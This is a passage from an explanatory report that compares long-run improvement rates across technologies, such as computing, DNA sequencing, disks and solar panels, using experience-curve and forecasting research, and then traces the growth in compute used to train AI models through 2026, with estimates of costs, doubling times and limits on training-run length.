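| Solar panel capacity per dollar | Price | 1975–2024 | 14% | 5.5 years | 500 | Roughly flat into early 2026 |
| Solar capacity installed | Quantity | 1976–2025 | 38% | 2.1 years | 8 million | Still growing |
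| Disk storage density | Performance | 1956–2025 | 35% | 2.3 years | Nearly 1 billion | About 10% a year since 2011 |
| Capacity of one optical fiber | Performance | 1970s–mid-2010s | 50% | 1.7 years | 10 million | Ordinary fiber near its limit |
| DNA sequencing, genomes per dollar | Price | 2001–2022 | 80% | 1.2 years | 190,000 | About 19% a year in one company's prices |

Which technology improved fastest can depend on the years chosen. DNA sequencing improved much faster than computing from 2008 to 2015 and much more slowly from 2015 to 2022. The best-known charts of sequencing costs begin in 2001, so they show a few years of ordinary progress before the sudden drop, which makes the drop look more dramatic. Computing's growth also looks faster when measured from 1945 instead of 1850.

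### How Sejnowski's claim holds up

Lighting improved at a few percent a year for two centuries, more than twice as long as electronic computers have existed. If Sejnowski meant that no technology has grown exponentially for longer than computing, he was wrong. But because lighting improved so slowly, this example does not affect his explanation of AI's progress.

A claim that nothing else has sustained such rapid growth is harder to judge. Over about eight years, DNA sequencing improved much faster than computing. The number of genomes that could be sequenced per dollar rose 2,000-fold between January 2008 and late 2015. Computing would have gained about 330-fold in that time, even at 110% a year, the rate of its best decade.

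Over 21 years, however, computing probably improved faster than sequencing. On Nordhaus's figures, calculations per dollar rose more than a million-fold between 1985 and 2006, compared with 190,000-fold for sequencing from 2001 to 2022. But Nordhaus found much faster progress in the 1990s than other economists did. If the other estimates are right and apply to the whole period, computing grew by about 45% a year, and sequencing improved faster over 21 years too. Nothing in the table has outpaced computing for as long as 50 years.

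Computing also has the largest total improvement in the table, but its lead depends on where each record begins. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866 carried about eight words a minute, or roughly 4 bits a second. The largest modern cables can carry several hundred trillion bits a second, about 100 trillion times as much. This is far more than the gain in calculations per dollar from 1945 to 2006, but it again compares the capacity of a whole installation with a price. The speed of the fastest computer grew more than cable capacity in half the time, rising 440-trillion-fold from 5,000 additions a second in 1946 to about 2.2 quintillion operations a second in 2026.

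The most charitable version of the claim is that no other technology has grown at least as fast as computing for at least as long. None of these cases refutes it. Growth in light lasted longer but was far slower, and sequencing grew faster but for a much shorter time. Sequencing would become a counterexample only if it returned to growth of about 50% a year and maintained it until around 2080.

Magnetic disks are the only other technology in this comparison whose growth came close to computing's. Disks met a standard of doubling every two years from 1956 until about 2011, but computing per dollar grew faster than that for most of the period, and growth in disk density has since slowed more than growth in computing. A comparison made in 2011 with a slower estimate of computing's growth could reasonably have found the two equal.

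### Rivals that use chips

Besides computing, the three fastest-growing technologies are disk drives, optical fibers and DNA sequencing, and all three depend partly on chips. A modern disk drive needs chips to position its head and correct errors, and manufacturers make the head with techniques similar to those used for chips. Since about 2010, optical fibers have relied on fast processors to separate the signal from the distortion. Sequencing machines produce billions of short fragments that only a computer can put in order, and Ultima's machines also do their chemistry on silicon wafers, according to BriefGlance's *Ultima Genomics Inc*.

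These technologies still count as examples of long exponential growth despite their dependence on chips, because a technology that improves by using chips has still improved. Computers in turn depend on disks and fibers. Chips also explain only part of the growth. The first disk drive used no chips, and fibers improved before 2010 mainly because of clearer glass, better lasers and optical amplifiers. Sequencing costs fell sharply because of a new way to read many DNA fragments at once, although this method would have been useless without cheap computing to process the results.

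If chips helped all three, their rapid growth is weaker evidence that unrelated technologies can grow as computing has. The remaining cases are much slower. Outside information technology and sequencing, solar panels have the fastest improvement in price or performance in the table, at 14% a year. Eighty years at that rate would give buyers about 36,000 times as much for their money, compared with more than 100 trillion times at computing's 50%. Solar cells use silicon too, but a panel has to be large to catch sunlight, so making its parts smaller does not multiply its output.

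## Research since 1936 on why technologies improve at different rates

The efficiency of engines rose by 1.6% a year over three centuries, while calculations per dollar grew by 57% a year after 1945. Economists and engineers have looked for general explanations of such differences since 1936, when the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published figures on the cost of building airplanes. Later researchers collected cost and performance records for dozens of technologies, from beer to memory chips, and used those records to test rival explanations.

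### Wright's experience curve

Wright found that the more airplanes of one model a factory had built, the less the next one cost. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) write the relationship as

cost = *a* × *y*^(−*α*)

where *y* is the number of units built so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *α* measures how steeply costs fall. Each doubling of *y* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*α*). A typical value is 0.8, which corresponds to an *α* of about 0.32. If the 100th airplane costs $100,000, the 200th then costs $80,000, the 400th $64,000 and the 800th $51,200. Each further saving of 20% takes twice as many airplanes as the one before.

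Wright's hypothesis was about the average labor cost of all the airplanes built so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. Once many airplanes have been built, this average falls by the same percentage each time the total doubles as the cost of the latest airplane does. Many people now call the pattern a learning curve, but Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright carefully avoided the term and proposed three explanations for his results.

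Economists later applied the curve to whole industries. Benson and Magee (2015) explain in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* that cumulative production then represents all kinds of effort, including research, not just practice on the factory floor.

### Sahal's result

Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost depend on time instead of production. In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed that the two laws can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, so that *y* is proportional to e^(*gt*), and that cost falls exponentially at a rate *m*, so that it is proportional to e^(−*mt*). Solving the first relationship for *t* and substituting it into the second gives

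cost ∝ *y*^(−*m*/*g*)

which is Wright's law with *α* = *m*/*g*. For example, if cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 7% every year. A researcher who looked only at dates and prices would see a Moore-type law.

The two laws have different consequences for policy. If production lowers costs, a government can make a technology cheaper by paying for more of it. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that advocates of public support for an industry often use this argument. If the rate at which costs fall depends only on time, extra purchases don't speed up the decline. Falling prices could also cause production to rise, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

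Lafond and colleagues looked for an answer in the production of military equipment during the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons because of the war rather than because weapons had become cheaper. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) reports that they found growing experience and a separate time trend each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs. Wright's law therefore seems to describe a real effect of production, but a simple experience curve would overstate that effect by including progress that would have happened anyway.

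### Testing the formulas on past data

In 2010 Bill Gates said that exponential improvement was rare and that information technology had spoiled people, a view much like Sejnowski's. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this view on cost records of 10 to 39 years for 62 technologies, most of them chemicals, electronic hardware or energy technologies. They compared six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to data from before a chosen past date and then forecasting the costs of later years.

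| Formula | What cost depends on | Quality of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a delay | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind, slightly worse for distant years |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse for the near future |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and current production | Worse for distant years |
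| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, inconsistent errors |

Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well but forecast badly, because its extra variable let it fit noise in the data. Goddard's formula represents economies of scale, the savings from running a larger factory. It did almost as well as Wright's, so scale probably explains much of what people attribute to learning.

Production of nearly every technology had grown roughly exponentially, which explains why Wright's and Moore's formulas performed so similarly. Nagy and colleagues also calculated *m*/*g* for each technology and found that it closely matched the *α* they had measured directly, as Sahal's result requires. But they couldn't tell the two laws apart without more technologies whose production had grown unevenly.

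Computing hardware followed the same kind of curve as other technologies, contrary to Gates's remark. Beer also became cheaper roughly exponentially, but far more slowly. Forecasting errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so the accuracy of a forecast depends much more on the technology than on the formula.

Later tests have not clearly shown which formula predicts best. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found Wright's law only slightly better than Moore's, and when one forecast was too high, the other usually was too. *Technological knowledge progress* (2023) applied the formulas to 66 developing and emerging economies from 1995 to 2017 and got mixed results that varied greatly with the formula. But it measured the technological knowledge of whole countries, so it is weak evidence about the cost of any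 particular product.

### Progress as a random walk

A trend line treats a bad year as a temporary departure. If a shortage raises prices, the forecaster expects them to return to the old line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a random walk with drift instead, in which next year's change starts from wherever the price is now:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + *μ* + *n*

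The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, negative for an improving technology, and *n* is a random shock whose typical size is *K*. Nothing pulls the price back to its old path, so the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, is

*K*² (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks, which would cause forecast errors even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second comes from estimating the drift from limited data, and it dominates once the forecast horizon is longer than the historical record.

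Even a long, steady record leaves a large uncertainty about the next decade. Farmer and Lafond's 38 years of transistor prices give a drift of −0.50 and a *K* of 0.24. Over ten years, the price is expected to fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. The formula gives a standard error of 0.86 on the logarithmic scale, so the actual price could easily be 2.4 times higher or lower than the forecast. Real shocks are also correlated, with good years tending to follow good years. Including that correlation raises the factor from 2.4 to about 3.2, which makes the likely fall between 50-fold and 470-fold.

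Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, each using only six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as their model predicted after they adjusted it for correlated shocks. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, so computing is less predictable than most technologies.

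The model assumes that each technology keeps the same drift. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) collects 11 data series in which progress paused, often for decades. It lists 18 plateaus and 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average and 78 at most. AI Impacts identified these periods by eye, and the collection does not show how common plateaus are among all technologies. But random shocks could hardly cancel out a constant drift for decades, so the drift must sometimes change. Farmer and Lafond accept that such changes occur, but found that they were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

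### Where computing ranks

Koh and Magee found that calculation improved faster than anything else they measured. From 1890 to 2004, calculations per second grew by 37% a year and calculations per dollar by 31%. Both figures average slow growth before 1945 and rapid growth afterwards. The overall ranges also overstate the gap between information and energy technologies. The energy that capacitors could store per liter grew by 21.5% a year, about as fast as information storage, although capacitors still held far less per liter than batteries.

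Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) later divided technologies more finely in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, which studied 28 domains, each defined by a function and the branch of knowledge used to perform it. Triulzi and Magee (2020) added two domains and published the measurements in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*. The table shows a selection of the rates, converted from logarithmic form to ordinary percentages. Where the records were long enough, the rates cover only the years after 1976.

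| Domain | Measure | Years of data | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical communication | Data rate times distance, per dollar | 1988–2002 | 92% |
| Wireless communication | Data rate | 1970–2009 | 66% |
| MRI scanners | Resolution per second and dollar | 1980–2006 | 61% |
| Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 1959–2007 | 54% |
| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 44% |
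| LED lighting | Light per lamp | 1972–2009 | 44% |
| Electronic computers | Calculations per second | 1943–2007 | 39% |
| Genome sequencing | DNA units read per dollar | 1970–2004 | 34% |
| Camera sensors | Sensitivity | 1987–2008 | 17% |
| Passenger aircraft | Passenger-miles per hour | 1926–1975 | 13% |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7% |
| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3% |
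| Hybrid corn | Yield per acre | 1996–2015 | 1% |

Electronic computers rank ninth of the 30 domains, and two of those ahead of them, memory chips and processors, are parts of computers. The figure for computers measures speed, not speed per dollar. Some of the fastest rates are based on few measurements, with six for MRI scanners and five for 3D printing, which ranks fifth.

Wireless communication is computing's most serious rival in the list. Its data rate grew faster than Nordhaus's figure of 57% a year for calculations per dollar. But its record covers 39 years, only about half as long as computing's, and radios depend heavily on chips.

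Computing belongs to the fast end of a continuous range of improvement rates. Magee's selection of technologies, which is broader than Farmer and Lafond's, has imaging, lighting and printing technologies near the top and several domains between 17% and 40% a year. Farmer and Lafond's data show a large gap instead. Five of their 53 technologies improved much faster than the rest: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes. A dollar bought about 43% more each year in laser diodes, the slowest of the five, but at most 13% more in any of the other 48. The gap probably reflects the choice of technologies. Farmer and Lafond used whatever cost data they could find, so 39 of the 53 are chemicals or metals.

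Singh and colleagues estimated rates of improvement for 1,757 domains, covering 97% of US patents from 1976 to 2015. They measured how central each domain's patents were in the patent citation network, and used the 30 domains with measured rates to convert centrality into a rate of improvement. The estimated logarithmic rates run from 1.9% a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8% for a kind of network software. More than 60% of the domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, according to ITIF (2020).

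The estimates for the fastest domains are unreliable. No measured domain had a logarithmic rate above 65%, so any higher estimate is an extrapolation. An earlier version of the method, which Triulzi and Magee describe, gives 102% for electronic computers, about three times the measured 33%. The finding that most technologies improve slowly is more reliable, because it concerns rates that researchers have observed.

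### Parts that depend on one another

Koh and Magee rejected two popular explanations for why computing improves so quickly. Information technology improved faster than energy technology in every period they could measure, but the gap should have been smaller in earlier periods if energy technology were slower only because it is older and closer to its limits. They also found steady exponential growth in many technologies that nobody had previously charted, so no one could have been aiming for those rates. This counts against the theory that progress is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which engineers meet a target because everyone expects them to, although the chip industry's roadmaps could have worked this way.

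They preferred an explanation based on modularity, the degree to which engineers can change one part of a design without having to change others. McNerney and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model. A technology consists of *n* components, and a change to one component affects *d* components, including itself. Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
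2. Find all the components that depend on it.
3. Draw new random costs for that whole group.
4. Keep the changes only if the group's total cost falls.

If a technology has one component whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a new design has probability *c* of being cheaper than the current cost, *c*. A cheaper design halves the cost on average, so the expected reduction per attempt is *c*²/2. Once the cost has halved, improvements come half as often, so each further halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. This produces a power law like Wright's.

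When components interact, a new design has to get several costs right at once, which happens less often. McNerney and colleagues derived

*α* = 1/(*γd*)

where *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If *γ* and *d* are both 1, costs fall by half each time the number of attempts doubles. If *d* is 3, they fall by about 20%, close to the typical value for experience curves. The number of components does not affect the long-run rate, so a chip with billions of transistors can improve as fast as a simple device if its parts are independent enough. When some components have more connections than others, the hardest one to improve eventually sets the pace for the whole technology.

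The engineer Daniel Whitney gave a physical reason why chips are more modular than engines. Chips process information at very low power, and designers can make each part draw almost no power from the part that feeds it, which lets them connect parts without redesigning them. In an engine or an aircraft, parts must transfer large amounts of power efficiently, so designers have to match them to one another. Heat, vibration and other side effects can be nearly as powerful as the useful work. Weight limits also push designers to give one part several jobs. Chips lost some of this advantage when heat became a major constraint in the 2000s.

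In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, Basnet and Magee (2016) tested the theory on patents from 27 domains. In each domain's 100 most-cited patents, they counted six words that often signal a conflict between parts, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Aircraft patents used these words most and CT scanner patents least. Domains with fewer of the words tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count. Random selections of 14 domains gave correlations between 0.41 and 0.81.

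A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about a third of the variation. Word counts are also a crude measure of engineering. Basnet and Magee had to leave out genome sequencing because the chemical formulas in its patents distorted the count. The causation could also be partly reversed, since inventors in a field that has stopped advancing may write more about the problems that stopped it.

### Gains from miniaturization

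Basnet and Magee expected only a moderate correlation, because their model includes a second factor, the effect of a design's dimensions on its performance:

rate of improvement = *K* × *A*/*d*

Here *K* is the growth rate of useful ideas, which they assume is the same for every technology, and *d* again measures interactions. *A* measures how strongly performance responds to a change in the design, such as making a part smaller.

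Chips improve greatly as their transistors shrink, as Dennard scaling showed. Solar panels gain nothing from being smaller, and airliner seats can shrink only so far because they must fit passengers. The same flow of ideas can therefore produce very different rates of progress in different technologies.

Basnet and Magee did not measure *A*, so they did not test this part of the model. Miniaturization also cannot explain all the technologies that improve quickly. An LED does not give more light when it is made smaller, yet light per lamp grew as fast as the number of transistors on a processor.

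### Borrowed progress and growing markets

A technology can also improve because others do. Among the 30 measured domains, those with patents more central in the citation network improved faster, with a correlation of 0.8 between centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate. Singh and colleagues suggest that central technologies benefit more from advances elsewhere. MRI and CT scanners, for example, need computers to turn their measurements into images. But inventors may also build on a technology because it is improving quickly, which would make its patents central without speeding it up.

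Greater effort within a field seems to matter less. Benson and Magee's *Correction* (2016) gives a correlation of only 0.38 between a domain's rate of improvement and its number of patents, a rough measure of inventive effort. The correlation with the number of citations those patents received within three years was 0.76, so improvement was more closely related to how quickly others used a domain's inventions than to how many it produced. Singh and colleagues also cite evidence that performance can grow exponentially even when the number of patents does not. Chip makers needed ever more researchers to sustain Moore's law, but rising effort may be necessary to keep a technology improving without explaining why it improves faster than another.

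Market growth could still speed up improvement by increasing production. In Sahal's formula, costs fall at the rate *αg*, so a technology improves faster if its output grows faster. Koh and Magee accepted that differences in demand might explain part of the gap in improvement rates between information and energy technologies.

But market growth alone cannot explain how fast computing has improved. On a typical experience curve, where each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 20%, calculations per dollar would grow by 57% a year only if cumulative output quadrupled every year. At that rate, cumulative output would have grown about 10³⁷-fold from 1945 to 2006. Yet all the world's AI chips at the start of 2026 were together only about 10¹⁸ times as fast as ENIAC. The cost of calculation must therefore have fallen by much more than 20% with each doubling of output, as McNerney's model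 would predict for a technology with unusually independent parts.

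## The computing used to train AI systems, 1950 to 2026

Developers can use more computing to train AI models when calculation gets cheaper or when they spend more on it. Until about 2010, training compute grew roughly as fast as calculations per dollar. Since then, it has multiplied by about four or five every year, far faster than chips have improved.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

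Developers often keep the training compute of their models secret, so analysts have to estimate it. If they know how many parameters a model has and how much data it was trained on, they can count the operations. Parameters are mostly the weights in the neural network. Language models read their data as tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

To process one token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Training then requires a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that most layers need two calculations in this pass, one for the effect of the layer's weights on the error and one for the effect of its inputs. Each takes about as much work as the original calculation, so the total is six operations per parameter per token:

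training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Some models use only part of the network for each token, and then only the active parameters count.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed of each chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. For large training runs it is usually 30–50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

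Both methods work for the original Transformer, the network design behind most language models, which Google researchers introduced in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. They trained the larger version, with 213 million parameters, for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. The formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is too high because about 61 million of the parameters are in tables that convert tokens into numbers, and looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. Without those parameters, the formula gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to the 7.0 × 10¹⁸ from Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count.

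The researchers trained this model for 3.5 days on eight Nvidia P100 chips, or 2.4 million chip-seconds. Each chip could do about 10 trillion 32-bit operations a second. At 30% utilization, the total comes to 7.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, within 10% of the count. The close agreement is partly luck, because 40% utilization would give 9.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

When a developer keeps a model's training details secret, analysts may have only leaks to work from. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the news publication Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so at 30% utilization the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵, but its documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of its least certain category, in which the true figure could be 31 times higher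 or lower.

If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such estimates can't be used as evidence that more compute improves performance, because the method already assumes that it does.

These figures normally cover only the final training run and leave out experiments and failed attempts. They also count an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one.

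### A faster trend after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects training-compute estimates for 123 milestone AI systems published since 1952. Each system had more than 1,000 citations, was historically important, marked an important advance or had a notable use. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months, with a central estimate of 21 months (given elsewhere in the paper as 20 and 18). From 2010 to 2022, the compute of most systems doubled about every six months.

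The earlier rate equals growth of 33–63% a year, a range that includes the 57% Nordhaus found for calculations per dollar. AI researchers could therefore have kept up that pace for almost 60 years without increasing their budgets. The evidence is thin, because only 19 of the systems date from before 2010 and the data do not include spending.

The computing used to train AI systems began growing faster in 2010, without a visible jump. By then researchers had been training neural networks on GPUs for several years, and networks with many layers were starting to beat other methods. The results barely change if the faster period begins in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won a well-known image-recognition contest.

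Sevilla and colleagues also saw a possible separate trend among the largest systems. From late 2015, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, some companies trained models with 10 to 100 times the typical amount of compute. The training compute of these models doubled about every ten months. But Sevilla and colleagues first picked out these models by eye and then chose a numerical threshold to match, and they are not confident that the models form a separate group.

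### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

The best-known estimate is older and shows much faster growth. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, May 2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That compute had risen more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. The post originally gave 3.5 months, as quoted by AI Impacts, and compared this with a Moore's law doubling time of 18 months, which the later version changed to two years.

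Amodei and Hernandez had only 15 systems, but the doubling time is almost the same with more data for the same years. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months among 31 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, another Go-playing program. They found slower growth when they extended the period to 2022. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

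AlphaGo Zero was also an unusual endpoint because most of its compute went into playing simulated games to produce training data. In 2024 Epoch AI used three times as many estimates to study frontier models, which it defines as those in the top ten by training compute when released. It found that growth slowed around 2018, to 4.2 times a year without AlphaGo Zero and a related program, or 3.3 times with them. Epoch AI suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, but it is not confident in this explanation.

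| Source | Systems | Period | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 1.5 times | 21 months |
| Amodei and Hernandez | 15 of the largest runs | 2012–2018 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 systems of ordinary size | 2010–2022 | 4.3 times | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 unusually large systems | 2015–2022 | 2.3 times | 9.9 months |
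| Epoch AI | Top ten at release | 2018–2024 | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Top five language models | Since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |

The 3.4-month doubling time was a fair description of a few exceptional years, but it predicted later growth very poorly. If the trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used about 70,000 times as much compute as it did.

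### The record since 2020

Language models caught up with the largest AI systems in training computation around May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the leading language models has since grown five times a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. In mid-2026 it still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-3 had used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the record rose about 1,700-fold in just over five years, or 4.3 times a year.

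Nearly all of that growth came before March 2025. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Its training used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost as much as Grok 4's. If no model had exceeded Grok 4's training compute by November 2026, average growth since GPT-3 would have fallen to 3.1 times a year. Fivefold annual growth since GPT-3 would by then have required a training run of about 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the size of Grok 4's.

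A larger secret run is possible, because the companies disclose so little. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models that probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it has no compute figure for several of the most important, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The available figures can also conflict. The list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed in a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending that this model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which would be roughly 9 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilization.

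### Reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

Training a language model has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, and in post-training, developers adapt it for use. Most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. This began to change around September 2024 with reasoning models, which improve through reinforcement learning. In this form of post-training, a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever succeeds.

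The new post-training methods let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In its example, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. GPT-5, released in August 2025, therefore probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest training runs kept growing.

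Developers could make such a saving only once. By one estimate, they could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and any further increase would raise the total substantially. For these reasons, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next major model would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

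OpenAI also lacked the chips for a much larger run in early 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the time. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and OpenAI also needed GPUs for experiments and serving its users. He did not expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027.

Spending on compute has kept rising since. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that money also pays for experiments and for running models, so the increase shows only that Anthropic could afford larger training runs. The fivefold trend is well supported up to early 2025 and unconfirmed after that.

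### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run, so the growth factors of the three multiply. Their logarithms add, so each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum. Epoch AI applied this method to frontier models from 2018 onward.

| Source of growth | Annual growth | 80% interval | Natural logarithm | Share |
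|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 0.525 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 0.425 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 0.344 | 27% |
| All three multiplied | 3.65 times | | 1.294 | 100% |

Faster chips contributed the least. Among the top five models instead of the top ten, the share from adding chips rises to 48%.

The product, 3.65, is lower than the annual growth factor of 4.17 that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute, mainly because of missing data. Analysts may know how many chips one model used and how long another took to train, so each growth rate comes from a different group of models. For models with data on all three quantities, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17. The calculation also leaves out utilization, which seems to have risen by about 10% a year,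 though only 22 models have data on it.

Longer runs cannot contribute at this rate for much longer. A developer who wants the best model by a certain date can start early and train for a long time, or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. Suppose that these improvements make each day of training more valuable at a logarithmic rate *g* per year, and that a run keeps the chips and algorithms it started with. The result of a run lasting *L* years is then proportional to

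*L* e^(−*gL*)

which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips offer 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year. This makes *g* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length about 8.6 months.

Training runs for leading language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach the limit on their length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from five times a year to about 3.6. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster or by spreading a run across several sites, as Google and OpenAI have already done for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

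### What training runs cost

Growth in training compute can also be divided into growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated what 41 frontier models cost to train. Because a company can reuse its chips after a training run, the paper counted only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. It assumed hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but by this method the final training run cost $40 million.

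Costs measured this way grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on chip rental prices were about twice as high but grew at a similar rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network connecting them 17% and energy 9%. These figures exclude staff pay, which, including company shares, made up 29–49% of total development costs for four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in more detail.

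Their trend pointed to a training run costing $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 had already cost around $500 million to train in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing by a factor of 3.5 a year.

| | Frontier models, since 2018 | Leading language models, since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 4.2 times a year | 5 times a year |
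| Growth in cost | 2.4 times a year | 3.5 times a year |
| Implied growth in compute per dollar | 1.75 times a year | 1.43 times a year |
| Share of growth from spending | 61% | 78% |

The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 falls between these two columns. GPT-4's final training run used 70 times as much compute as GPT-3's, while the cost of hardware over all of development rose about 22-fold, from $4 million to $90 million. Compute per dollar therefore roughly tripled in under three years, or grew about 1.5-fold a year, and spending accounted for 73% of the increase in compute. On any of these figures, cheaper computing accounted for less than half of the growth in training compute, although Sejnowski credited AI's progress to the exponential growth of computer power.

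These factors do not quite multiply to 4.2 either. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the price-performance of chips improved by a factor of 1.38 a year, and multiplying this by 2.4 gives only 3.3. They point out that their rate is for 32-bit arithmetic, so it leaves out the gains from matrix units and shorter numbers. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* credits the switch to shorter numbers with an eightfold improvement in ten years, or a factor of 1.23 a year. Including it raises the product to 4.1. The remaining gap could easily come from rising utilization or from differences in the models and years that each study covers.

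This division counts longer runs as spending, because a company that uses its chips for longer pays more for the run. If cost instead means the purchase price of the whole cluster, which grew 2.5 times a year, run length becomes a separate factor. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.35 for price-performance and 1.4 for run length gives 4.7, close to the 4.6 times a year that Epoch AI estimated for training compute in 2025.

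### Growth on constant budgets

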